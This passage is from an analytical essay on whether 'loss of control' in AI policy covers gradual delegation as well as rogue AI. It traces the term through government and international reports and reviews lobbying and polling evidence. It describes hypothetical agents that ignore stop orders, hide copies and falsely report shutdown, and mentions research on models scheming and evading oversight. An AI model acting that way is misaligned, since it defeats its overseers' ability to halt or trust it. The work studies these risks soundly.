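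One of the claims on Bales's list is that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems that pursue goals. Slow delegation would make that claim true but do little to support the others. It can remove an obstacle to takeover without making takeover likely, and the UK government claimed no more than this in 2023. Bales explicitly sets aside the possibility that the world might become too complex for people to steer, so his doubts do not apply to the version of the reply in which delegation becomes permanent by itself.

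Another complaint, common in online discussions, is that this second version is vague. It doesn't identify the decisive steps or what people should measure, and some of its symptoms, such as growing inequality, could occur without humanity as a whole losing control. The complaint is fair about timing and probabilities but less fair about mechanisms, since Kulveit and colleagues explain how each system could stop depending on people and suggest measurements such as AI's share of economic output. But they too list where any tipping points lie as an open question, and a regulator would need to know that before calling a situation irreversible.

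Some critics doubt that human disempowerment has to be bad. AI systems might govern better than people do, and Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society is different from a loss of democratic control. A defender of the phrase can agree that some transfers of power would be improvements and still object to a permanent one. People may be wrong about what is good for them, as Bostrom argued, so they need to be able to change course. If they handed power to AI systems permanently, they could not take it back after finding that AI rule didn't suit them.

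The most serious objection to the slow story is that well-aligned AI would help people correct their mistakes. An AI auditor could check what happened to the applicants the lending model refused, trace the links between the lender, the employer and the ministry, and warn people where the process was heading. In the model, such AI would make the chance of reversal rise over time, as in the last row of the table, and almost every society would recover within 30 years.

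Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, and their own proposals include AI delegates that represent people's interests and better forecasting tools. But they argue that aligning each system with its developer's intentions is not enough. A lender's AI can do exactly what the lender wants while making life worse for borrowers. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method that engineers in other fields use to analyse accidents in complex systems, and note that a hazard can arise even when every component behaves as intended.

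Whether the auditor helps will therefore depend on who runs it and whether anyone has to act on its findings. If the lender owns it, its report may be accurate but go unread outside the company. An independent regulator with the power to order changes could make much better use of the same system.

### The same end, different remedies

Even if slow failures end in irreversible loss of control, governments may not be able to prevent them the way they would prevent a rogue AI. A stroke can follow years of high blood pressure or a sudden injury to an artery, so a doctor couldn't tell from the diagnosis alone what would have helped ten years earlier.

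Kulveit and colleagues, who ask for substantially different research and policy, propose four kinds of work:

- **Measuring human influence.** Governments could track AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand.
- **Limiting AI's influence.** They could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to pay for human participation.
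- **Strengthening people's influence.** This could include faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI outputs that people can understand without help.
- **Aligning whole systems.** Researchers would study how to keep a mixed society of people and AI serving human interests, which is a different problem from aligning one model.

*Gradual Disempowerment* says that limits on AI will probably work mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that acts alone may fall behind. The paper also says that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this gradual loss of human influence.

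Kasirzadeh similarly recommends different institutions for decisive and accumulative risks. For decisive risks, she recommends central control, with emergency plans and international monitoring of advanced AI, much like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for dangers to the whole banking system. She thinks governments can combine the two approaches, but an agency set up only for decisive risks would not do the work needed for accumulative ones.

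The timing also differs. In the pattern where the chance of reversal halves each year, nearly nine in ten of the societies that ever recover do so within the first three years. In case B, officers are still signing off on loans at that stage, and nothing has happened that anyone would call a loss of control. An official who waited until "loss of control" was accurate would have missed almost every opportunity to act.

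Some measures would help against both a takeover and ordinary dependence. In either case, the permission limits that Stix and colleagues recommend would keep the ministry's agent from moving money without approval. But they would not keep a loan officer employed, and somebody would have to keep defending the limits against commercial pressure during the years when the AI seemed to be working well.

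## Whether the term always covered slow failures

A defender of the term "loss of control" may not need to predict how case B ends. If the term has always covered people handing their decisions to AI, then critics who think it refers only to a rogue machine have misunderstood it. The closest anyone comes to making this argument is a remark in the first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, that there are "multiple versions of loss of control concerns", including passive ones. The report was describing the field rather than defending the term, so using the remark this way is an inference.

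The reply claims both that the phrase has included slow failures from the start and that the definitions an official would find today are broad enough to include case B. The texts support the claim about current meaning fairly well but the historical claim poorly.

"Slow" is also ambiguous. An AI system could take decades to become uncontrollable and still end up as a rogue AI. Critics are worried about people slowly delegating decisions to AI systems that don't resist them, so a text supports defenders of the term only if it covers that kind of delegation.

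### Before anyone used the label

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. The people of Butler's imaginary country have destroyed their machines because a scholar persuaded them that machines were evolving and would come to rule. The comparison is more useful to a defender than Turing's sentence itself, because part of the scholar's argument is about dependence. He points out that many people already spend their lives tending machines, and claims that if every machine and all knowledge of how to make them vanished, humanity would die out in six weeks. That could be true even if no machine wanted anything. People in the fifteenth year of case B are in a milder version of this position, since they can't switch off the systems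 that pay their wages and pensions.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, gave two warnings about delegating to machines, neither of which involves a machine that resists. In 1950 he warned that a machine that learns might make decisions people would not accept, and that anyone who hands it their responsibility will find the responsibility coming back to them in a worse form. In 1960 he added that a machine may act too fast for people to gather the information they need to step in, so they should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

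I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, offers the critics better support. In 1965 he predicted that a machine cleverer than any person would design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

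The early worry was therefore mixed, and it included dependence. But none of these writers was dividing the risks of AI into categories, so a defender has to look at texts that use "loss of control" as a heading to find out what it covered.

### Superintelligence under one heading, dependence under others

One such text is *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), the founding memo of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a programme that commissions a report on AI and society every five years. The memo lists 18 topics for the study. Under "Loss of control of AI systems", Horvitz described speculation about "superintelligences that do not act in accordance with human wishes", and asked whether such outcomes were possible. He also mentioned a "slow, insidious course", but he was describing how the machine's intelligence might develop, not people gradually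 handing control to it, so the phrase gives the term's defenders little support.

Most of what people would now call passive loss of control appears elsewhere in the memo. Horvitz put the automation of work under economics, the persuasion of voters by machines under democracy, and people's dependence on machines under psychology. Under "Collaborations with machines" he mentioned China Airlines flight 006. In 1985 an engine on that Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot kept correcting for it while the captain concentrated on the falling airspeed. When he disconnected the autopilot, the plane rolled over and dropped about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. Pilots would call that a loss of control, and it came partly from trusting automation too much. Horvitz wrote of the "baton of control" passing between machines and people, but he treated that subject separately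 from the loss of control of AI.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar distinction in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019). The problem of control is how people can stay in charge of machines more intelligent than they are. Russell also took dependence seriously. He observed that each generation has had to teach the next how to run civilisation, which he estimated has taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning in total. Once machines can run it, the practical reason to learn disappears, and people may stop. He called this enfeeblement, and the retired loan officers of case B are a small example of it.

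Russell's account counts against the defender, though, because he treated enfeeblement through dependence on machines as a danger that would remain after researchers had solved the problem of control. In the last chapter of his book, one of the best-known on the subject, he supposes that researchers have built machines that people will not lose control of, and then asks what could still go wrong. His answers include misuse and enfeeblement. He thought the remedy for enfeeblement would have to be mainly cultural, because no technical fix can make people want to stay capable.

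Other writers were using the phrase more loosely. According to Uuk and colleagues, Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, argued that fully delegating decisions to AI would itself be a loss of control, because the system would then follow its own goals instead of people's commands or intentions. Chin and colleagues cite a 2021 workshop paper, *Loss of Control: "Normal Accidents" and AI Systems*. "Normal accidents" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's name for disasters that arise from the way the parts of a complicated system interact. Such disasters are much closer to case B than to a superintelligence.

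### What British officials wrote in 2023

The early government record is inconsistent on whether "loss of control" covers slow failures. In its introduction to the Bletchley summit, the UK government left mass automation to other bodies and defined it in a glossary as a process that leads to software completing tasks faster, more efficiently and more cheaply than people can. The early years of case B fit that definition, so a delegate who had read only the introduction would have expected other bodies to handle case B.

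The UK government's discussion paper of 25 October is the defender's best evidence. In the section on loss of control, officials wrote that people "may increasingly hand over control of important decisions to AI systems". They added that loss of control "could be accelerated" if AI systems act to increase their own influence. Only something that can happen anyway can be accelerated, so on this account delegation is enough to produce a loss of control, and a rogue AI would make it happen faster.

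Officials also described the delegation as already under way. Their examples were recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. Organisations keep using these algorithms because they are cheap or often do at least as well as people. AI might come to steer society against its long-term interests "even without any intention by any AI developer". Many people could notice this and still find it hard to stop, as with climate change. Case B describes the same process, except that it adds lenders and ministries.

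Although the paper discussed delegation first, it gave the topic three paragraphs and spent about ten on AI that actively reduces human control. Those included a list of abilities the AI might use, such as manipulation and hacking.

Officials also didn't use the heading for every harm from misaligned AI. They dealt with biased decisions in an earlier part of the paper, where they said such decisions can have serious consequences in areas like financial lending and noted that discrimination by a model can be seen as "a kind of alignment problem". The self-employed woman whom the lending model wrongly turns down in the sixth year of case B would probably belong there. In the paper's terms, she has suffered from misalignment but not yet from loss of control, which begins to apply as people find it harder to take the decisions back. So even the broadest of the early texts supports only the claim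 that "loss of control" can include slow failures, not its use as a name for misalignment in general.

A week later, the summit held a roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, Josephine Teo. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a summary of the day's discussions, lists six points from the roundtable. Most concern future systems that might evade human oversight, and whether governments should restrict or even pause some development in the meantime. But under the sixth, the summary also says that "There are decisions that should not be handed to an AI system" and that society has to work out how to avoid overreliance.

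This is evidence that the participants saw overreliance as part of the subject, because they offered avoiding it as a way to prevent loss of control, but the evidence is only one sentence. Another roundtable discussed the integration of AI into society, including its effects on democracy, fairness and economic opportunity, so delegates who wanted to talk about AI in lending and hiring could do so there. Horvitz had made much the same division nine years earlier.

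### The international reports

The January 2025 report was the clearest statement yet that loss of control has a passive form. It defined a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". One paragraph covered passive scenarios, and the rest of the section covered active ones, which the report said were more commonly discussed. A diagram divided the active cases by whether somebody had designed or instructed the AI to undermine control, and its caption noted that the unintentional ones had received most of researchers' attention. The report listed passive loss of control among the gaps in the evidence, as a subject with "particularly limited study".

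One of the two works cited for the passive version of loss of control, in which people stop supervising machines, was by Russell. *Human Compatible* discussed this dependence as a problem that would remain after the control problem was solved. Six years later, an international report included it in the definition of loss of control, though the idea itself had hardly changed.

A year later, the term again only partly covered slow failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) kept nearly the same definition but used a footnote to limit the section to active cases. The footnote describes passive scenarios as ones where "the broad adoption of AI systems undermines human control through over-reliance", and points to a section on human autonomy that partly discusses similar scenarios.

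Because the report is long, many officials will read only the box of key information at the start of each section. In 2025 the box referred to requirements for "commonly discussed" loss of control scenarios, which left room for others. The 2026 box dropped that qualification and stated that systems would need advanced capabilities "to cause loss of control", including the ability to evade oversight. The lending model in case B can't evade oversight, so someone who read only the 2026 box would conclude that case B is not a loss of control, although the report says elsewhere that it could be a passive one.

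The section on autonomy does not make up for this, because it mainly covers AI's effects on its users. Bengio and colleagues discuss users' loss of skills, their readiness to accept a machine's mistakes, and their attachment to AI companions, some of which have tens of millions of users. In one study of 666 people, those who used AI tools more heavily rated their own critical thinking lower. The section describes people like the loan officers in the early years of case B, but not the woman whose application they reject, because she never uses the AI.

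The officers' dismissal belongs in the section on labour markets, and the section on reliability mentions that interacting AI agents might fail together, as the lender's, employer's and ministry's models could. Case B is a loss of control because a whole country may be unable to take its decisions back, and neither section covers that question.

The definition widened again in July 2026, when the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda meant to complement the international report, included "passively ceding control" as well as AI that undermines control. It called the scenarios diverse and, citing Kulveit and colleagues, added that loss of control could come about through gradual, systemic changes in which AI gains economic, cultural and governmental influence. Bengio sat on the steering committee and his co-author Stephen Clare was a contributor, so the wider definition did not come from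 a rival group.

The Singapore contributors' priorities under the heading are narrower than their definition. They want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, ways to check the AI systems that supervise other AI, and measures of how far companies have automated AI research. The last priority is about delegation, but only inside AI companies. On gradual disempowerment, they saw "value in understanding" how it works and in having informed conversations about it, which would give a banking regulator little to do.

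### Applying the definitions

The two cases show that a few words can make a large difference. The table shows case A once the grid agent has spread to machines nobody can list, and case B in its fifteenth year.

| Text | What counts as loss of control | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz, 2014 | Superintelligences act against human wishes | No, the agent is not superintelligent | No |
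| UK discussion paper, October 2023 | People hand over decisions and struggle to take them back, or AI seeks influence | Yes | Yes |
| First International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path back | Yes | Only if there is no clear path back |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | The same, but regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Yes | Arguably yes by the definition, but the footnote sets it aside |
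| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | AI operates outside human control, with no clear path back, including when people cede control passively | Yes | Only if there is no clear path back |

Case B has a path back, since a government could slowly train new loan officers. It therefore might not qualify under the 2025 wording. It might qualify under the 2026 wording, which also covers cases where the path back is "extremely costly", but the 2026 edition leaves case B out.

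A strict reader could also object to applying the term to case B. The 2025 report defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it. Nobody in case B can oversee the systems properly, but anyone with the authority can still halt them. Both international reports are also about general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, whereas a model that only scores loans is narrow. A good deal of slow delegation may happen through ordinary software of this kind. The British government's 2023 paper avoids this problem by using narrow systems as examples, even though it is about the most advanced general-purpose models.

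The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes loss of control as gradual but defines it narrowly. It compares loss of control to the way a Hemingway character goes bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly", and rejects the Hollywood picture of a single night with flashing red lights. Yet it defines the term as models diverging from authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the results. The lending model in case B never clearly does that, because it scores loans as the lender authorised it to, and the damage comes from everyone relying on the scores. The institute recognises elsewhere that people can gradually give up their authority to AI, but a reader with only this definition would imagine a model slowly escaping its limits.

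### How much of the claim survives

The term did not always cover slow failures. People have worried about dependence on machines for as long as they have worried about takeover by them, but Horvitz and Russell both treated dependence as separate from loss of control, and the term expanded to include it later. A defender could make the narrower claim that the term has covered slow failures for as long as governments have used it. This is nearly true, since the discussion paper came out a week before the summit that established the term. But the summit's own introduction is evidence against it, and the 2026 international report shows that even writers who accept the passive form may leave it out of the discussion.

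"Loss of control" has been defined broadly. Barrett and colleagues found meanings that range from an AI copying itself out of its developer's computers to gradual disempowerment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* likewise reports that existing definitions differ significantly in scope and timescale. A critic who says that the term simply means rogue AI is therefore mistaken about a large part of the literature. But because definitions vary, a reader can't assume the broad sense when someone uses the phrase without explaining it.

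### What a broad definition achieves

Doctors can diagnose a heart attack in a patient who has no chest pain. But many people picture a man clutching his chest, so someone who feels only sick and breathless may blame indigestion and stay at home. The medical definition covers this patient, but it helps only those who reach a doctor.

A broad definition of loss of control has a similar limit. It helps people who already have something like case B in mind. A civil servant who wants to study how far ministries depend on AI can point to the Singapore Consensus and ask for money from a loss of control budget, and a colleague who objects that this isn't what the phrase means will be wrong. That is useful, but a minister who knows the phrase only from speeches won't get the idea for the study from the definition.

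Gruetzemacher (2026) provides some evidence that definitions do influence specialists. He took his definition from the 2026 international report and introduced the danger with the usual examples of scheming, deception and resistance to shutdown. But he also included a slow failure, the "slow capture" of organisations by AI, although the report had used the definition only for active failures. Uuk and colleagues, by contrast, studied only power-seeking, even though their definition allows for passive cases and even for an AI that is merely unpredictable.

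Many writers define the subject broadly and then study the active part, partly because it is easier to test. A researcher can put a model in a simulated office and see whether it disables a monitor, but nobody can run the same kind of test on a country's banks and ministries, so evidence builds up faster on the active side. The 2025 report then concentrated on the cases that researchers had discussed most. If officials use such reports to decide what to fund, subjects with little evidence will continue to lack it. It is hard to say whether this has happened, but a broad definition wouldn't prevent it.

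### Whether breadth makes the term less concrete

Using the term this broadly also weakens its defenders' reply that concrete scenarios give policymakers something to act on. If "loss of control" covers an agent that ignores an order to stop, a chain of lenders and ministries, and a research laboratory that automates its own oversight, officials can no longer tell from the phrase what to prepare for.

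*Engineering a Safer World*, whose author modelled loss of control risks for the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, makes the same complaint. It describes the term as "quite slippery", hard to analyse and hard to communicate. The essay recommends considering whole systems, on the principle that safety belongs to a system and not to any one part of it. This approach draws on cybernetics, Wiener's field, and suits case B well, because each model there could pass inspection while the arrangement as a whole failed. But the term would not need this approach to be usable if it were already concrete.

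The two replies can still be reconciled if officials write "active" or "passive" whenever the difference affects who should act. "Fire" covers both a burning pan and a burning forest, and fire services have detailed plans for each because whoever raises the alarm has to say what is on fire. Similarly, a grid operator would know that it needs a way to cut off an agent, and a banking regulator would know that it needs lenders to keep some staff who can do the work.

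The qualifier would have to appear in headings and summaries, where people who never read the definitions would see it. Defenders would then keep "loss of control" as the name of a family of risks and rely on the qualifier to make sure readers remembered slow failures.

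## Whether vivid scenarios move lawmakers and the public

A scenario can help officials plan only if they take it seriously. A practical defence of the phrase "loss of control" therefore assumes that stories about machines escaping human control get lawmakers and voters to act, and do so better than a broader or drier account of misalignment would.

None of the evidence discussed here comes from a direct test, which would give similar lawmakers the same briefing with and without a vivid scenario, or with two different names for the risk, and compare what they did. Some comes from a lobbying campaign, where nobody knows how a different message would have fared. Opinion polls record how worried people are but not why. Experiments on the public compare messages, but they mostly vary the subject of the message, not its vividness.

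### ControlAI's briefings

The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings she gave in the United Kingdom between September 2024 and February 2026. She gave 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff. MPs made up 42% of the sample, and the rest came from the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

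ControlAI asked the parliamentarians to sign a statement. The statement cites a warning by Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, although staffers and MPs who saw the statement early on had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

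So alarming language does not necessarily put politicians off. But the statement doesn't contain the phrase "loss of control" or describe how extinction would happen.

The campaign's success rate also needs careful interpretation. In May 2025, García Martínez reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed. A year later, lgonza and a co-author put the rate at about 48.5% in an assessment on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. They counted only politicians who had a meeting and had not supported the campaign before it.

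This way of counting is sensible because it doesn't attribute to a briefing support that ControlAI already had, but it leaves out many of the signatures. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories and had held a little over 160 meetings. If all 160 counted towards the rate, they would have produced about 78 signatures (0.485 × 160), so roughly 47 must have come from people the rate excludes.

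Parliamentarians who signed after a meeting may have had reasons other than what they heard there. García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing her to colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. Parliamentarians who accept an invitation to discuss AI are probably also easier to persuade than those who ignore it.

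The assessment has no comparison group of parliamentarians who heard a different message. Instead, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill. That suggests ControlAI recruits quickly, but the eight campaigns had different subjects, staff and requests, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the message. Both assessors disclose that they belong to a community that ControlAI staff helped to found.

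García Martínez gives scenarios little credit in her own account. She writes that if she opened by claiming that AI could cause extinction, the listener would ask how, and she would lack the standing to answer convincingly. Stories about AI escaping containment "can seem abrupt" to people who haven't heard the background. She begins instead by showing them the names of the scientists and company heads who signed the 2023 warning. The signatures she collected are therefore weak evidence that vivid scenarios persuade politicians, and better evidence that politicians will accept an alarming conclusion from people whose authority they recognise.

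Her reliance on authority suggests a different defence of the phrase, although she doesn't make it herself. When she raises loss of control, she can cite the first International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and a 2025 speech by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. A campaigner who invented a new name for the danger would have no such sources to cite. Any established term has this advantage, whatever picture it brings to mind. Someone worried about case B, in which lenders, employers and ministries gradually hand their decisions to AI, could now use the phrase with similar support by citing the wider definition in the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

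García Martínez finds examples helpful, particularly on loss of control, but prefers real ones. She recommends a video under two minutes long about Apollo Research's experiments on scheming, which is when AI models pursue aims they hide from people. Many of the politicians and staff she met had seen only unimpressive AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" Evidence of what a system has already done can correct that impression without requiring anyone to believe a prediction.

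One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She has since tried to mention practical steps earlier in the conversation. This supports the reply that policymakers need something to act on, but the parliamentarian wanted a concrete task rather than a more detailed disaster scenario.

The campaign has led to at least one such task. In March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's input, drafted an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but the House of Commons had not considered it when lgonza and the co-author wrote in May. The power would suit case A, in which a grid agent ignores an order to stop, but in case B a shutdown would stop people's wages and pensions. The amendment doesn't show that the campaign narrowed the MPs' attention, because ControlAI set out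 to warn them about superintelligence, not lenders.

Crisis exercises such as RAND's Day After AGI come closer to real decisions than signatures do. Participants start from a crisis the organisers wrote, though, so their choices can show what officials might do if they believed a scenario, but not whether it would convince a sceptic. To measure the effect of vividness, the organisers would have to give some groups a duller account of the same crisis.

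### A fall in public concern that may not have happened

According to a claim in online discussions, the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that studies public attitudes to AI, found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even as warnings about extinction became more common. If true, this would count heavily against dramatic warnings.

The foundation's announcement of *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes one survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. A single survey can't measure a change over two years, so the 67% figure would have to come from an earlier poll, perhaps with different questions or in different countries.

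Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), two of whom work for the foundation, draw on the same Seismic survey in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* but report no such fall. Citing that survey and a 2023 British government survey, they write that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60%. They acknowledge that some other polls suggest a decline in concern about AI's harms. Still, the halving is not a safe basis for any conclusion about how warnings affect the public.

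Small choices about wording and counting can easily produce a gap that large. In summer 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 American adults about several worries and published two of the results as *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* and *People worry AI could dominate humans*.

| Worry | Extremely or very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Concerned to any degree |
|---|---|---|---|
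| Loss of human oversight in AI use | 58% | 27% | 85% |
| AI dominating humans | 41% | 28% | 69% |

The 85% and the 41% come from the same people in the same week, so the difference between them does not show that concern halved.

The poll is also weak evidence that Americans don't need a picture of rogue AI to say they are concerned. More people were worried about "loss of human oversight", which fits case B at least as well as case A, than about "AI dominating humans", which describes a takeover. However, the broader wording may have attracted people with all sorts of complaints, including some about ordinary software.

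People may tell a pollster they are worried about AI but care more about other problems. When Seismic asked people in five countries to rank the problems that mattered to them, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. If lawmakers respond to what voters care about most, concern that people express only when a pollster asks about AI will have little effect on them.

### Experiments with messages

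Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. A typical respondent saw each message about three times.

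The test used maximum difference scaling, in which a message scores above zero if people choose it as the best more often than as the worst. The theme of jobs came first and children also did well, while existential risk came last overall. Most groups ranked existential risk last or second to last, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth out of six.

The method separates messages well because respondents can't rate them all highly. But some theme had to come last, and a message can lose most of its comparisons and still persuade people. The result shows that existential risk moved these respondents less than jobs did. It doesn't show that the existential risk message failed to move them, or that hearing it made them do less.

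Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weak results for existential risk partly to its being abstract and remote from people's lives. A defender of scenarios could take that as a reason to describe the risk more concretely, but the study's other findings make this less promising. A message's theme mattered more than its presentation, and on jobs and children, plain statements of risk did better than emotional storytelling. One mental health message was a very short first-person story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what’s even real anymore." People disliked it so much that it lowered the average for the whole theme.

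Appeals to consensus also did worse than plain statements of risk, although ControlAI opens its briefings with such an appeal. The audiences and requests were different. A politician who signs a public statement may have to defend it to colleagues and reporters, and a list of famous scientists helps with that. Someone reading one sentence in an online survey doesn't need that help.

The ranking might help case B, which involves jobs, pay and pensions. Campaigners could illustrate it with the self-employed woman whom the lending model wrongly refuses. But interest in jobs may not turn into demands for human oversight. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but seldom saw the threat to them as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

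Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the answer, since they argue for campaigns about everyday harms. A separate group, Social Change Lab, reached a similar result in Britain. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described plans for message experiments in Britain and the United States, with eight conditions in each country. The British trial, in March 2026, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and then measured their willingness to act. On the reported index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people who would act.

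Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a poll, because the groups should have been alike before they started reading. The American test didn't include environmental harms, and which theme comes out on top depends on which ones researchers include. Like the American test, the trial mainly compared topics. A better test of the reply would give one group a bare warning that people might lose control of AI, a second group the story of case A, and a third the story of case B, each ending with the same request.

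Such a test could also show whether the story of case A makes people care less about case B. The nearest existing evidence is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Stories about existential risk didn't make participants less worried about current harms, and they consistently gave problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs priority over the catastrophes.

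*US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, a survey of American adults, supports the same conclusion. People who agreed with one statement about AI's risks tended to agree with the others. Support for a statement about ethical problems was higher when it did not contrast those problems with "speculative" risks. Some of the apparent conflict between the two kinds of worry may therefore come from questions that ask people to choose between them.

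### How detail can mislead

A vivid scenario can also be too persuasive. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In their best-known example, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

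Experts made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would both happen. The second group gave higher probabilities, apparently because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

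The rule they broke is that, for any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A),

which can't be larger than P(A). Every detail in a story multiplies its probability by a number no greater than one. The table builds up case A in this way, with invented figures for a single year.

| Detail | Chance, given the rows above | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system that runs critical infrastructure ignores an order to stop | 2% | 2% |
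| The infrastructure is an electricity grid | 25% | 0.5% |
| The system has a copy on a second server | 20% | 0.1% |
| It reports that it has shut down | 50% | 0.05% |

The full story is 40 times less probable than its first line. A minister might still find it more believable, because each detail helps explain how the failure could happen.

Case B has the same weakness, because it needs six things to happen: lenders, employers and ministries must each automate their decisions, their systems must come to rely on one another, the lending model must go wrong, and the error must go unnoticed. If each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole scenario would have about a 12% chance (0.7⁶).

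A defender can answer that case A stands for many similar stories about water, railways or hospitals, and that nobody offers it as a forecast. If 40 such stories each had a 0.05% chance, and no two could happen together, the chance that one of them would happen would be 2%, the figure in the first row. An official who limits an agent's permissions because of the grid story may also prevent some of the others. Detail can also correct the opposite mistake, since people may dismiss a danger because they can't imagine how it would happen.

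This answer is good if officials estimate the chance of the general event before using the story to plan. If they base their estimate on the story, they could set the wrong priorities. When officials compare two routes to extinction, a tenfold error in either probability can reverse their order, and a vivid account of rogue AI might be enough to cause an error that large.

The answer also depends on what an official thinks the story is an example of. A minister who takes case A as an example of AI systems disobeying orders will prepare for other disobedient systems, but not for case B. If the minister instead takes it as an example of people being unable to take back control, they might also think of the lenders in case B. A second story would help the minister choose between these readings, but more detail about the grid would not.

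### When real events replace scenarios

Since July 2026 campaigners have had less need for invented scenarios because they can cite real incidents. That month Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that some of their AI models had acted on their own, beyond the tasks people had set them, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. A few days earlier, two former Anthropic safety researchers had said publicly that existential threats from AI were receiving too little attention.

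Trippenbach and colleagues found signs that events attract more interest than warnings. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. They explain this partly by the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They also warn that search figures are volatile and don't predict lasting political pressure.

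Americans' awareness of extinction risk from AI rose in 2026. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports on surveys in which Americans listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century. Respondents counted as aware if they listed AI, robots or computers. The share was 7% in December 2022, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026.

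With 300 people in each survey, the latest rise of ten points has a sampling error of about seven points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The observatory suggests that the "rogue AI summer" and its media coverage may have contributed, along with faster progress in AI. The survey can't separate these causes, and awareness had been rising for three years before the July disclosures. The survey also measures only fear of extinction, so someone who worried constantly about case B but didn't expect it to kill everyone would count as unaware.

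People were already imagining takeovers before the summer. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on an international poll by the research company Public First in which loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". That supports the critics' belief that people tend to picture rogue AI, but it doesn't show that they got the picture from a phrase used in policy documents, since films had supplied it long before.

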